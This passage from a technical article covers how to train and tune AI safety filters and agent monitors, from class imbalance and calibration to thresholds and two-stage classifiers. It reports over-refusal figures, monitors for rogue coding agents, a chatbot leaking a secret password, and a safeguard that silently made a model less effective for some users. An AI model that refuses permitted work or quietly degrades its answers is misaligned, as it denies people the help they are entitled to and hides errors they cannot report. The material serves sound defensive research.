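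Such errors usually start with an imbalance in the training data. The phrase "all immigrants" appeared in 21 training examples, 17 of them hateful, and the classifier learned to treat the phrase itself as hateful. One of the four acceptable examples was a warning that threatening to kill immigrants leads to jail. To find more such phrases, the team removed words from each flagged example until its score fell below 0.8, which cut the average length from 722 characters to 16. They judged that about 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe and reviewed the other 3% by hand. A developer can do the same with a filter's false alarms, then write pairs for the words that keep appearing.

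Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers used similar contrasts on a larger scale. Its rules for harmful content about chemical weapons cover purifying restricted chemicals, scaling up production and developing release systems. Its rules for harmless content include purifying natural gas, scaling up farm production and developing release systems for computer programs. They also include crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as creating a fake ID, because this filter isn't supposed to flag them.

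Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested what these rules contributed by removing the harmless examples generated from them, while keeping a fixed set of ordinary harmless conversations. Including the generated examples improved robustness to attacks by over 40%. Harmless examples help catch attacks because the team set its thresholds to limit false alarms, so a filter that scores harmless text lower can use a lower threshold and catch more. Early experiments also suggested that the team could reduce false positives by adding harmless categories that the previous version had wrongly blocked, which amounts to mining whole topics instead of single answers.

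### Harmless requests that sound harmful

A developer can also generate such cases before any user sends them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too much, gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) generates training prompts of 18 types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, history, satire and professional contexts. A safety classifier then removes any that are harmful. That check is necessary, but it probably also removes some harmless prompts that the classifier misclassifies, which would have been the most useful ones.

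*SSP-Bench* (2026) prompts its generator to write short, direct questions without justifications such as "for my thesis", because real users rarely explain themselves. If every harmless example contained a justification, a filter might learn to treat justifications as a sign of harmlessness, and attackers can easily supply them.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses harmless requests framed like attacks, with role-play or hypothetical scenarios. A model with 8 billion parameters refused them in 17.5% of tries. The method samples four answers to each request and drops the request if all four are refusals, which removes 9% of the requests. If every request were equally likely to be refused, it would remove only 0.1%. The model therefore seems to refuse some requests almost every time, and the dropped requests account for about half of all refusals. The model most needs correcting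 on these requests, but the method has no acceptable answer to train on. *Safety for Whom?* also drops prompts that its target model won't answer. A developer could have another model or a person answer such prompts instead.

Filters can be tested on XSTest, a public set of harmless prompts written to resemble unsafe ones. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) used it to compare defences against attacks on language models. Two of the defences raised the refusal rate on XSTest by 8.3 and 16.1 percentage points, although they refused fewer than 1% of ordinary questions on science, mathematics and programming. Testing only on ordinary questions would have suggested that they do little damage. The paper's own defence, which combines a classifier that reads the prompt with one that reads the response, refused 15.6% of XSTest prompts, compared with 12.2% for the undefended model. The response classifier alone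 added many refusals and the prompt classifier alone added none, so the developer should test each part of a filter separately.

Older test sets of this kind may be too easy for the best models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave several of them to six production models and found that the models refused almost nothing in the classic sets. A developer can now learn little about such a model from a good score, and will learn more from false alarms found in its own traffic. Because these sets contain prompts and the example filter scores answers, the developer must also have the assistant answer each prompt and confirm that the answer is acceptable.

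### Averages hide the worst topics

Constitutional Classifiers raised refusals on Claude's ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. Sharma, Tong and colleagues also measured the effect on chemistry, where harmless questions look most like the harm:

| Harmless material | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 1.5% |
| Users' chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4%, beyond the 3.6% that the model itself refused |
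| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a harder, more technical test | 26% |

The overall rate is an average over topics, weighted by how often each one comes up, so a rare topic can have a high rate without raising the average much. Suppose 10,000 of the example assistant's 10 million daily answers concern advanced chemistry, and the filter wrongly blocks 26% of them. Those 2,600 blocked answers are only 0.026% of all traffic. But a chemist who asked ten such questions would have about a 95% chance of at least one block, if the blocks were independent. The rate for a working chemist is probably lower than 26%, because GPQA's questions are unusually difficult.

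The developer should therefore report false positive rates separately for the topics closest to the harm, and search those topics as well as general traffic for harmless examples. A larger classifier may also help. Sharma, Tong and colleagues compared classifiers of different sizes at equal robustness and found that the larger ones generally blocked fewer of the chemistry questions. They concluded that the smaller ones lacked the expertise to judge technical text, and more examples may only partly make up for that.

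### When hard negatives lower recall

Adding hard negatives eventually makes a filter miss more harm. If the training set has 400 harmful answers and 10,000 acceptable ones that closely resemble them, the filter learns that text of this kind is usually fine and gives all of it lower scores, so recall falls if the threshold stays the same.

The trade may still be worthwhile. Suppose a round of mining cuts the example filter's false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% and its recall from 90% to 60%. At a base rate of 0.1%, precision rises from 8% to 38%, but the filter misses 4,000 bad answers a day instead of 1,000. A developer filtering invented citations might accept that, but it would be a bad trade for a filter meant to catch workable poison instructions.

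Some of the lost recall may come only from lower scores, and a lower threshold can recover it. To see whether mining has damaged the filter, the developer should compare recall on held-out positives before and after each round, with the threshold adjusted to give the same false positive rate. If recall still falls, the most likely causes are wrong labels and cases so close to the definition of the harm that judges can't label them consistently. Sharma, Tong and colleagues left out automatically generated "harmless" attacks for the second reason. The developer should have the newest negatives relabelled first, and remove those on which careful judges still disagree.

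The balance of the training set also matters. Object detectors like those Shrivastava and colleagues improved normally trained on one object for every three background regions, and removing that ratio lowered mean average precision by about 3 points. Choosing examples by loss made a fixed ratio unnecessary, because if the network got worse at recognizing objects, its loss on them rose and they filled more of each batch. Mining only false alarms lacks this correction, so each round should also add positives that the filter missed and some randomly chosen ordinary negatives.

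## Training on data with more bad examples than real use has

The example developer now has 400 bad answers and 10,000 acceptable ones to train on. About 3.8% are bad, which is 38 times the base rate in use if that rate is 0.1%, and about 3,800 times if it is 1 in 100,000. Even so, acceptable answers outnumber bad ones by 25 to 1, a gap researchers call class imbalance. The number of bad answers usually matters much more than this ratio, though many researchers copy or reweight the bad answers until both classes count equally.

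### What imbalance harms

Most of the theory concerns logistic regression, a simple classifier that assumes

log odds that x is bad = α + βx

Here x is a list of numbers describing an answer, β sets how much each number counts, and the intercept α is the same for every answer. If the developer discards nine-tenths of the acceptable answers at random, the odds that any given kind of answer is bad rise tenfold in the remaining data. The log odds rise by the same amount for every answer, so only α changes. The developer can correct for this by adjusting α or moving the threshold.

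A shortage of positives does more damage, because it makes β inaccurate. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, King and Zeng (2001) explain that an example contributes information in proportion to π(1 − π), where π is its probability of being positive. An answer with a 0.1% probability contributes about 0.001, and one with a 20% probability contributes 0.16. Positives usually have higher probabilities than negatives, so each one contributes more information. In a dataset on wars, where each record covered a pair of countries in one year, only 1,042 of 303,814 records were positive, and King and Zeng concluded that researchers could leave out nearly 300,000 of the negatives.

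Wang (2020) proves in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* that the error in α and β shrinks with the square root of the number of positives, not the size of the whole dataset. In a simulation, Wang raised the number of examples from 1,000 to 1 million, but the average number of positives rose only from 20 to 160. The mean squared error in β fell about ninefold, roughly matching the eightfold rise in positives.

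The proof assumes that the event stays unlikely whatever the features are. Wang's example is a car accident, which remains improbable even when the driver is on the phone. This assumption fits filters less well, because the text of an answer can make it almost certain that the answer is harmful. The theorem is therefore useful for filters but isn't guaranteed to hold for them.

Having few positives also makes the estimated probabilities too low. In a simple case, King and Zeng's approximation gives an intercept error of about −1/(2k) for k positives. The estimated odds are therefore about 5% too low with 10 positives, while the error is negligible with 400.

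### How many negatives to keep

Suppose the developer has k positives and keeps m random negatives for each. When the features reveal little about the label, Wang's formulas reduce to the variance of a difference between two averages, 1/k + 1/(mk), which equals (1/k)(1 + 1/m). The first factor depends only on the number of positives, and the second is the ratio of this variance to what it would be with unlimited negatives.

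| Negatives per positive | Variance, compared with unlimited negatives | Increase in standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 41% |
| 2 | 1.50 | 22% |
| 5 | 1.20 | 10% |
| 25 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.5% |

King and Zeng advise collecting no more than about two to five negatives per positive when each negative costs money. In Wang's simulation with about 400 positives, training on equal numbers of positives and negatives lost a lot of information, while using 25 negatives per positive did almost as well as using all the data. *Optimal Downsampling for Imbalanced Classification with Generalized Linear Models* (Chen, Blanchet and colleagues, 2024) calculates the best number of negatives per positive when computing time also matters.

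When a harm is rare, ordinary negatives (acceptable answers) take almost no effort to collect. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the developer can label 10,000 random answers acceptable without reading them and expect 0.1 wrong labels. At 0.1%, about 10 labels would be wrong, which is tolerable in a training set with 400 positives. At 5%, about 500 would be wrong, so the judges have to read the answers, but about 19 of every 20 they label will be negatives.

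These figures are for negatives chosen at random. In Wang's formulas, discarding the negatives that look most like positives loses the most information. The developer should therefore keep all of these hard negatives whose labels it trusts, and apply the limit of about 25 negatives per positive only to easy ones.

Wang, Zhang and Wang (2021), in *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data*, turn this into a procedure that also works for neural networks. A rough first classifier scores the negatives, and the developer keeps each with a probability π(x) roughly proportional to its score. (*Surprise sampling* describes an earlier method of this kind, by Fithian and Hastie.) The software adds log(1/π(x)) to the classifier's log odds for each example during training, but not when the classifier is in use. The added term is 0 for a negative that was certain to be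 kept and 6.9 for one with a 1 in 1,000 chance. Correcting the log odds in this way avoids the very large weights that would otherwise let a few examples dominate training. The procedure needs a recorded selection probability for every negative and assumes that the developer kept all the positives.

### Four remedies

| Remedy | What the developer changes | Effect on a well-fitted classifier |
|---|---|---|
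| Upsampling | Uses each bad answer w times | Multiplies the odds by w |
| Class weights | Multiplies the loss on bad answers by w | Multiplies the odds by w |
| Focal loss | Shrinks the loss on answers that are already easy | Pulls scores towards 0.5 |
| Moved threshold | Acts at a lower score | Leaves scores unchanged |

The usual class weight is the number of negatives divided by the number of positives, as in *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (2026). For the example developer it is 25. Upsampling the positives by 25 gives the same total loss, so with enough data and a flexible enough classifier, weighting and upsampling produce the same scores. A threshold of 0.5 on those scores flags the same answers as a threshold of 1/26, or 3.8%, on a classifier trained without weighting or upsampling.

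With limited data, copying positives at random can do slightly worse. Wang shows that the variance can rise by up to 25% if the number of copies of each positive varies by chance. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) points out that copying also makes the positives look more tightly clustered than they are.

Some developers use less extreme weights. The class-balanced loss, which *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (2026) describes, weights each example in a class of n examples by (1 − b)/(1 − bⁿ), on the assumption that later examples mostly repeat earlier ones. With b = 0.999, 400 positives count as about 330 distinct examples and 10,000 negatives as about 1,000. Each positive then gets about 3 times the weight of a negative, compared with 25 times if weights were inversely proportional to class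 size.

Focal loss responds to difficulty more than to rarity. If q is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, the loss is

−a(1 − q)^γ log q

With γ = 2, the loss on an acceptable answer is cut by a factor of 10,000 if the classifier gets it right with 99% confidence, but only by a factor of 4 at 50% confidence. This works like a soft form of hard negative mining. At γ = 0, focal loss is the ordinary loss with a class weight a. According to *Learning under Localized Minority Imbalance* (2026), the usual default for the rare class is a = 0.25, so positives get less weight than negatives. The study of app reviews instead sets a to the share of negatives, which would be 0.96 for the example developer. Two filters trained with focal loss may therefore weight positives very differently.

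Developers who train with focal loss have to recalibrate the scores before reading them as probabilities. With γ = 2 and equal class weights, for example, the loss is lowest when answers that are bad 0.1% of the time get a score of about 7%.

### Does rebalancing help?

Researchers have studied rebalancing most carefully in medicine, where it has mostly failed to help. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained prediction models on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. They used random oversampling, random undersampling and SMOTE, which creates new positives by interpolating between real ones. None of the methods ranked patients better: AUC, the probability that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative, fell by 0.002, 0.004 and 0.01 respectively. All three also worsened calibration, making the predicted probabilities less accurate.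 The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) cites a similar result from 1,566 models built on four health databases. The review also found that none of the 71 empirical studies it examined had measured calibration, which helps explain why the damage often goes unnoticed.

These outcomes were more common than the bad outputs a filter usually has to catch, with rates between 1.85% and 35% in the ten datasets. There is less evidence for language models, but it supports the same conclusion. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025) found that upsampling significantly improved several older text classifiers but made little difference to Gemma, Mistral and Llama-2. A pretrained model probably needs fewer examples to recognise a threat.

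In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) compared two versions of Llama Guard, a filter for unsafe requests, that they had fine-tuned on text from Taiwan. The training data for one version was 7.2% unsafe, the share they took as natural, and the data for the other was half unsafe.

| | 7.2% unsafe | 50% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 16,267 | 2,336 |
| Precision | 99.2% | 96.2% |
| Recall | 94.0% | 96.2% |
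| False positive rate | 0.2% | 0.9% |

The test had only 665 examples, so the differences amount to about four false alarms and three missed positives. Both training sets contained about 1,170 positives, but the balanced one had one negative per positive and the other had about 13. The result supports keeping more negatives, but it can't show whether the ratio matters when the data are otherwise the same. A fairer test would have trained on all 16,267 examples with and without class weights. The full dataset had a natural ratio, but nearly half its unsafe examples were machine-written, and its safe ones came from text that automated tools had scored as low in toxicity.

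Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HoloAegis*, tested a filter that compares new text with clusters of known examples. They varied the share of toxic text in its training pool but kept a natural test set. Reducing the share from 7.5% to 5% made almost no difference. At 1%, AUC fell from 0.955 to 0.931, and the false positive rate at 90% recall rose from 10.8% to 21.0%. A simpler filter that compared text only with known toxic examples also got worse, which suggests that the loss of toxic examples caused the decline.

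The best argument for rebalancing applies to models large enough to fit every training example perfectly. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) shows, in a simplified mathematical setting, that noise from the common class can dominate what such a model learns about the rare one. Moving the threshold can't fix that. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) also warns that corrections made after training may do worse than those made during it. However, it aims to reduce balanced error, which gives each class's error rate equal weight and isn't what a filter usually needs. In *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), the best weight depended on the number of examples and the model's size, and with only 20 examples it was well above the ratio of the classes.

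Drawing positives more often also makes training steadier. Neural networks train on small batches, and at 25 negatives per positive, about 28% of batches of 32 contain no positives. A reasonable approach is to train first on the data as they are, then try a moderate weight on positives, such as 5, and compare recall at the same false positive rate on held-out data. Comparing the two classifiers at a threshold of 0.5 would favour the weighted one merely because its scores are higher.

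### Correcting for the changed base rate

A classifier trained on enriched data gives scores that are right for that data and too high for ordinary traffic. As with flags, the odds that an answer is bad are the prior odds times a likelihood ratio, here that of its text. If the likelihood ratio is the same in training and in use, only the prior odds need replacing:

real odds = score odds × [p/(1 − p)] / [s/(1 − s)]

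where p is the base rate in use and s is the share of bad answers in the training set. King and Zeng make the same correction by adjusting the intercept.

If a classifier trained on equal numbers of bad and acceptable answers gives an answer a score of 0.9, the score odds are 9 and the training odds are 1. The odds that the answer is bad in real use are therefore 9 times the base-rate odds. At a base rate of 0.1%, that is 9 × 0.001/0.999, or about 0.009, so the answer has about a 0.9% chance of being bad.

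| Score after balanced training | Base rate 5% | Base rate 0.1% | Base rate 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 0.9 | 32% | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 0.99 | 84% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 50% | 1% |

The developer's actual mixture of 400 bad examples to 10,000 good ones gives training odds of 0.04. At a base rate of 0.1%, an output that scores 0.9 then has about an 18% chance of being bad. If the developer also gave bad examples a class weight of 25, the effective training odds are back to 1, and an output with the same score has a 0.9% chance of being bad.

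The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of p. If that estimate comes from 10 bad answers in a labeled random sample of 10,000, the chance of harm at a balanced score of 0.9 could be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. The correction lets the developer read a score as a chance of harm, but it doesn't change the order of the answers, so the filter gets no better at separating bad answers from acceptable ones.

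### When the correction gives wrong answers

The formula assumes that bad answers in training look like bad answers in use, and that acceptable answers in training look like acceptable answers in use. King and Zeng give the example of a study that compares liver cancer patients at a local hospital with healthy people from the whole country. The patients also differ in that they seek medical care, and in the comparison this would look like a sign of cancer. One solution is to take the healthy group from people who had the same test and did not have the disease. Similarly, a filter's bad and acceptable training examples can be taken from the same source.

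The formula is correct only when the developer sampled each class at its own rate. Active selection breaks this assumption because it chooses answers by their text before anyone knows their labels. At a base rate of 0.1%, the keyword screen described earlier selected a labelled set in which 7.2% of the answers were bad. Among suspicious answers, 8% are bad both in that set and in traffic, so a classifier that gives them a score of 8% is already right. Applying the formula would divide the odds by about 78 and wrongly reduce the score to 0.11%. Most real training sets combine sampling by class with selection by text, so no single factor will correct them.

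Adversarial writing changes what the positives look like. Suppose 5% of real bad answers describe the harm indirectly, but writers trying to fool the filter produce so many of these that they make up half the training positives. After the usual correction for the base rate, the odds are ten times too high for indirect answers and about half what they should be for plain ones. Mined negatives make scores for similar text too low.

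Synthetic positives can have the same effect. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, applied the formula to classifiers trained with SMOTE on five public datasets. The average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies rose from 0.090 to 0.096, so the correction didn't help. Fitting a new scale to held-out data reduced the gap to 0.026. Liu suggests that SMOTE's interpolation changes what positives look like, but didn't test that explanation separately.

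### Recalibrating on real traffic

When the assumption fails, the developer should fit the scores to what the judges find in traffic. There are two standard methods. Platt scaling fits

log odds = a + b × (log odds of the score)

and the base-rate correction is the special case in which b is 1 and a comes from the formula. Isotonic regression instead fits any curve that never falls as the score rises, which is more flexible but needs more data. The labels must come from answers that the classifier didn't train on.

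At a base rate of 5%, a random sample works well, since 2,000 labels would contain about 100 bad answers. At 0.1%, the same sample would contain about two. The developer should then sample high-scoring answers more heavily and use the recorded selection probabilities to correct for the uneven sampling. A random sample of 2,000 answers flagged by the example filter would contain about 165 bad ones, enough to fit a curve above the threshold. Another 1,000 labels from unflagged answers would probably contain no bad ones, so the scores below the threshold would remain uncertain.

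If 1 in 100,000 answers is bad, 2,000 randomly chosen flagged answers would contain about two bad ones. The judges would do better to label every answer in the highest band of scores. They would then estimate that band's rate of bad answers at 3.8%, with an interval of roughly 2.8% to 5.2%. That isn't enough to draw a detailed curve, and it provides little information about lower scores.

Researchers disagree about how much recalibration can fix. In Liu's tests, one round of recalibration made SMOTE-trained classifiers better calibrated than those trained on the original data. But Andersen and colleagues describe earlier simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which standard recalibration couldn't always correct the poor calibration. One reason may be that these methods adjust each score using only the score itself. If a plain and an indirect answer both score 0.7 but have different chances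 of being bad, they will still share a score after recalibration. The developer then has to change the training data, or calibrate the two kinds of answer separately if it can tell them apart.

### Methods that learn without labels

A developer who can't label data reliably, perhaps because the judges can't recognise the harm, might try a method that needs no labels. One such method, contrast-consistent search, takes two versions of a question, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no", and looks for a direction in a language model's internal activity that gives them confident, opposite scores. Researchers had mostly tested these methods on balanced data. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested them on sequences of computer commands of which 50%, 99% or 100% were safe.

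When at least 99% of the command sequences in the training data were safe, no method trained on them detected malicious sequences with an AUC above 0.75. A classifier trained on labels for a separate, easy task (judging which of two numbers is larger) reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model. The imbalance couldn't affect this classifier because it needed no examples of commands.

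Compared with training on balanced data, contrast-consistent search and a related method did much worse on mathematics when every training solution was correct, but as well or better when every solution was wrong. Canavan and colleagues found this surprising, and it means that imbalance doesn't always ruin such methods.

The results on commands are still discouraging for rare harms. A pool that is 1% malicious has ten times the proportion of malicious examples found in traffic with a 0.1% base rate, and a developer without labels can't simply rebalance it. Canavan and colleagues suggest guessing the labels with a weak classifier and then resampling, but they didn't test this, and the resampled pool would reflect the weak classifier's blind spots.

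## Setting the filter's threshold and arranging its stages

A calibrated score estimates how likely an answer is to be bad, but the probability at which the filter should act depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

### The cost rule

Let q be the probability that an answer is bad, A the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If the filter acts, the expected cost is (1 − q)A, because acting is a mistake only when the answer is acceptable. If it does nothing, the expected cost is qM. Acting is cheaper when qM is larger than (1 − q)A, which rearranges to

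q > A / (A + M)

Elkan (2001) derives this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and points out that it can be right to act on a case that is probably harmless. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

The base rate p doesn't appear in the rule because q already includes it. In odds form, the rule is to act when the likelihood ratio of the answer's text is above (A/M) × (1 − p)/p. With A and M unchanged, that threshold is about 1 at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and about 100 at 1 in 100,000, so the filter needs much stronger evidence to act on the rarer harm. If A or M changes, the developer of a calibrated filter only has to move the threshold, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains.

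Elkan also warns that all gains and losses must be measured from the same baseline. A developer who counts a delivered good answer as a gain of 1 and a blocked one as a loss of 1 counts the same loss twice, which doubles the penalty for a false alarm.

The rule applies to each answer separately, so a filter's average precision can hide flags that do more harm than good. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the example filter's flags fall into the three score bands described earlier. Suppose the filter refuses every flagged answer, and one miss is as bad as 1,000 wrongful refusals.

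| Band | Bad answers a day | Acceptable answers a day | Share bad | Net benefit, in wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20 | 90,000 | 0.02% | −70,000 |
| Middle | 30 | 9,000 | 0.3% | +21,000 |
| Highest | 40 | 1,000 | 3.8% | +39,000 |

Refusing all three bands gives a total of −10,000, which is worse than having no filter. Refusing only the upper two gives +60,000, even though the filter then misses 30 bad answers a day instead of 10.

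### How far to trust a very low threshold

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested the rule on models that either act automatically or pass a case to a person. When a wrong action was counted as ten times as bad as a review, a well-calibrated model using the rule's threshold had an average loss of 0.248 per case, close to the 0.234 it got with a threshold fitted to data. A poorly calibrated model had an average loss of 0.99, which fell to 0.79 after recalibration.

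The results were less orderly when a wrong action counted as much as 100 reviews. For one model, the fitted threshold depended on a few errors and had a loss of 0.90 on new data, compared with 0.59 for the rule. For another, recalibration raised the loss from 0.83 to 1.01, because a correction that works for most scores can be wrong at the extremes.

Filters for rare harms operate at those extremes. If the judges labelled 10,000 answers with scores near a 0.1% threshold, they would find about 10 bad ones, and the true share could still be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. The developer should therefore calculate the net benefit at several plausible thresholds and prefer one that works reasonably well even if the scores are off by a factor of two.

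### Matching the action to the precision

How bad a false alarm is depends on what the filter does when it flags an answer. Suppose silently drawing another answer unnecessarily is a tenth as bad as a wrongful refusal, a wrongful account ban is 1,000 times as bad as that refusal, and each action would prevent the same harm. These numbers are invented, but they show how far apart the thresholds for these actions can be.

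| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Threshold | Bands it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw another answer | 0.1 | 0.01% | All three |
| Refuse | 1 | 0.1% | Middle and highest |
| Ban the account | 1,000 | 50% | None |

Drawing another answer incurs the same loss whether or not the first one was bad. For actions like this, the threshold is that loss divided by M, which is almost identical to A/(A + M) when M is large.

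At the example filter's false positive rate of 1%, redrawing wrongly rejected answers means writing 100,000 extra answers a day, an increase of only 1%. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, tested a version in which six copies of a checking model vote on each draft, and the assistant writes a new one unless at least four approve. In one test, a customer-service bot was supposed to keep a password secret. It revealed the password in 11 of 50 unchecked answers (22%), but in only 3.2% of 1,000 approved answers. Getting those 1,000 answers took 1,137 drafts, only one of which was wrongly rejected. Most of the expense came from the checks, since each check cost more than writing an answer.

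Redrawing needs a limit, though. If the assistant answers some prompt badly every time and the filter misses a tenth of bad answers, the first draft has a 10% chance of getting through. Allowing up to three drafts raises the chance that one gets through to 27%, assuming the misses are independent. The filter should therefore refuse after one or two failed redraws. Redrawing also doesn't help when every correct answer looks harmful, as Redwood's researchers expected for tasks that require a particular result.

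Sending the request to a weaker model is a compromise between redrawing and refusing. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers passed flagged requests on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic acknowledged that some of the flagged requests were harmless, but argued that an answer from the older model was far better for the user than a refusal. With this arrangement, a false alarm gives the user a weaker answer instead of none, so the threshold can be lower than for refusal.

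Silent actions do little harm only if the user gets an equally good answer. Fable 5 also had a safeguard that made it less effective, without telling users, when they tried to develop competing models. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to the announcement quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). Within days, the company apologised and made the safeguard visible. It said, in a statement Willison reproduces, that invisible safeguards can be narrower and cause very few false positives, but that choosing them was "the wrong tradeoff". Users who don't know about a false alarm can't report it or switch to another model, so an invisible false alarm may do more harm than a visible refusal.

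### What reviewers can read

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) criticises traditional cost-sensitive methods for having to decide every case instead of being able to leave doubtful ones to a person. For a filter on this scale, the number of cases that can be left to a person is limited more by how many people are available than by the cost rule.

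At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the example filter raises about 100,000 false alarms a day along with its 90 correct flags. At two minutes per flag, reading them all would take nearly 480 people working seven hours a day. If the developer cut the false positive rate to 0.05% without losing recall, the filter would raise about 5,000 false alarms a day, and under 2% of its flags would be correct. Reading all the flags would still take about 24 people.

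Five reviewers can read 1,050 answers a day. They will find about one bad answer if they choose at random from the original filter's flags, but about 40 if they start with the highest scores, because they can then read the whole top band. If the number of reviewers is fixed, the developer should therefore set the threshold at the lowest score they can reach in a day. If the flags cover harms of different severity, the reviewers should start with the flags that have the highest q × M.

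The developer must also decide whether to hold flagged answers for review. Holding them makes about 1,000 users a day wait for an answer that turns out to be acceptable. If flagged answers are sent right away, review comes too late to stop the harm, though it can still lead to a ban or supply labels for training.

Bans can often be wrong even after review. Suppose a reviewer confirms 95% of the bad answers in the top band and wrongly confirms 1% of the acceptable ones. The result would be 38 correct bans and 10 wrongful ones every day. A second reviewer would help, but probably less than the error rates suggest, because the acceptable answers the first reviewer got wrong are likely to be the most misleading ones.

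### Benchmarks that restate precision

The developer needs to know a filter's precision at a realistic base rate to choose an action that suits it. Some benchmarks for monitoring AI agents now convert their results from balanced test sets to this figure.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can tell from an agent's early, innocent-looking steps that it is heading for an unethical act. It recalculates precision assuming that 8% of cases are bad. A monitor counts as informative if it misses at most 25% of bad cases and has a precision of at least 70%. None of the models in the main comparison met both criteria. Gemma3-27B missed only 14% of bad cases but had a precision of 35%, while GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms in the test but missed 31%.

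*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that check each step of a coding agent's work. The best monitor, a language model, had 95% accuracy on a test where half the agents had gone rogue. At a base rate of 8.1%, its precision would be 60%. A monitor that looked for 847 suspicious patterns in the code had 86% recall, but its precision at the same base rate would be 9%.

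Restating the results like this is a clear improvement, but 8% is still far too high a base rate for many harms. *PreAct-Bench* took its figure from studies of malicious user queries and notes that models may misbehave at a different rate. *StepShield* used the share of rogue cases in its own larger test set. If 0.1% of cases were bad, the precision of *StepShield*'s best monitor would fall to 1.7%, and at 1 in 100,000 it would be 0.02%. At that precision, a flag could justify little more than a closer look by another model.

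### Two-stage filters

A two-stage filter provides that closer look automatically. A classifier that takes little compute reads everything and passes suspicious cases to a more accurate one that takes more. A false alarm at the first stage adds only a little computing time, so that stage's threshold can be very low. It also needs to be low, because the second stage can't catch a bad output that the first stage doesn't flag.

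Cunningham and colleagues built such a filter in Constitutional Classifiers++. They set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks that testers had collected, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. The first classifier used about a third as much compute per input as the second. If running the second on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the two stages together take about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, with about 77% of that used by the first stage.

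To reduce computation further, they replaced the first stage with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the assistant's internal activity while it writes. The assistant has already computed that activity, so the probe adds almost no computation. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the final score combined the outputs of the probe and the larger classifier. The table compares the systems they built, with the computation used by the oldest design set at 100.

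| System | Computing cost | Production traffic refused | Serious breaches per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.5 |

The savings in computation are large. Part of the drop from 150 to 27.8 came from a newer second-stage classifier, which alone cut computation threefold, but the probe then cut it by a further factor of about eight. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. The differences in robustness are less certain, because the four rates come from only 13, 2, 5 and 1 breaches.

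The same announcement reports that refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two-stage design explains little of that. Adding a second stage lowered the refusal rate only from 0.038% to 0.036%, and the rate for the oldest design in the table was just 0.073%. Better classifiers and different thresholds probably account for most of the fall. The 0.38% and 0.05% figures also measure different things. The first was an increase in refusals, which Anthropic's 2025 announcement described as not statistically significant. The second was the share of all traffic that the new system flagged in a month when it ran on trial alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5.

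A first stage that uses little compute shouldn't be able to flag a run without a further check. Felicia and colleagues tested a pattern-matching monitor that decided the cases where its confidence was high and passed only the rest to a language model. The combination wrongly flagged 44% of clean runs and caught 76% of rogue ones, compared with 5.6% and 95% for the language model alone.

*UCCI* (2026) studies when to pass a query from a cheap model to a costly one. It proves that, under certain conditions, a single threshold on the cheap model's probability of error gives the lowest cost. One condition is that the costly model is equally accurate whichever queries it receives. That is doubtful for a filter, because the first stage sends the second stage the cases that are hardest to judge. The developer should therefore measure the second stage's error rates on the answers that reach it, since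 rates measured on ordinary traffic will be too low.

### Flag rate and false positive rate

Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which is a false positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, which is a flag rate and also includes correct flags.

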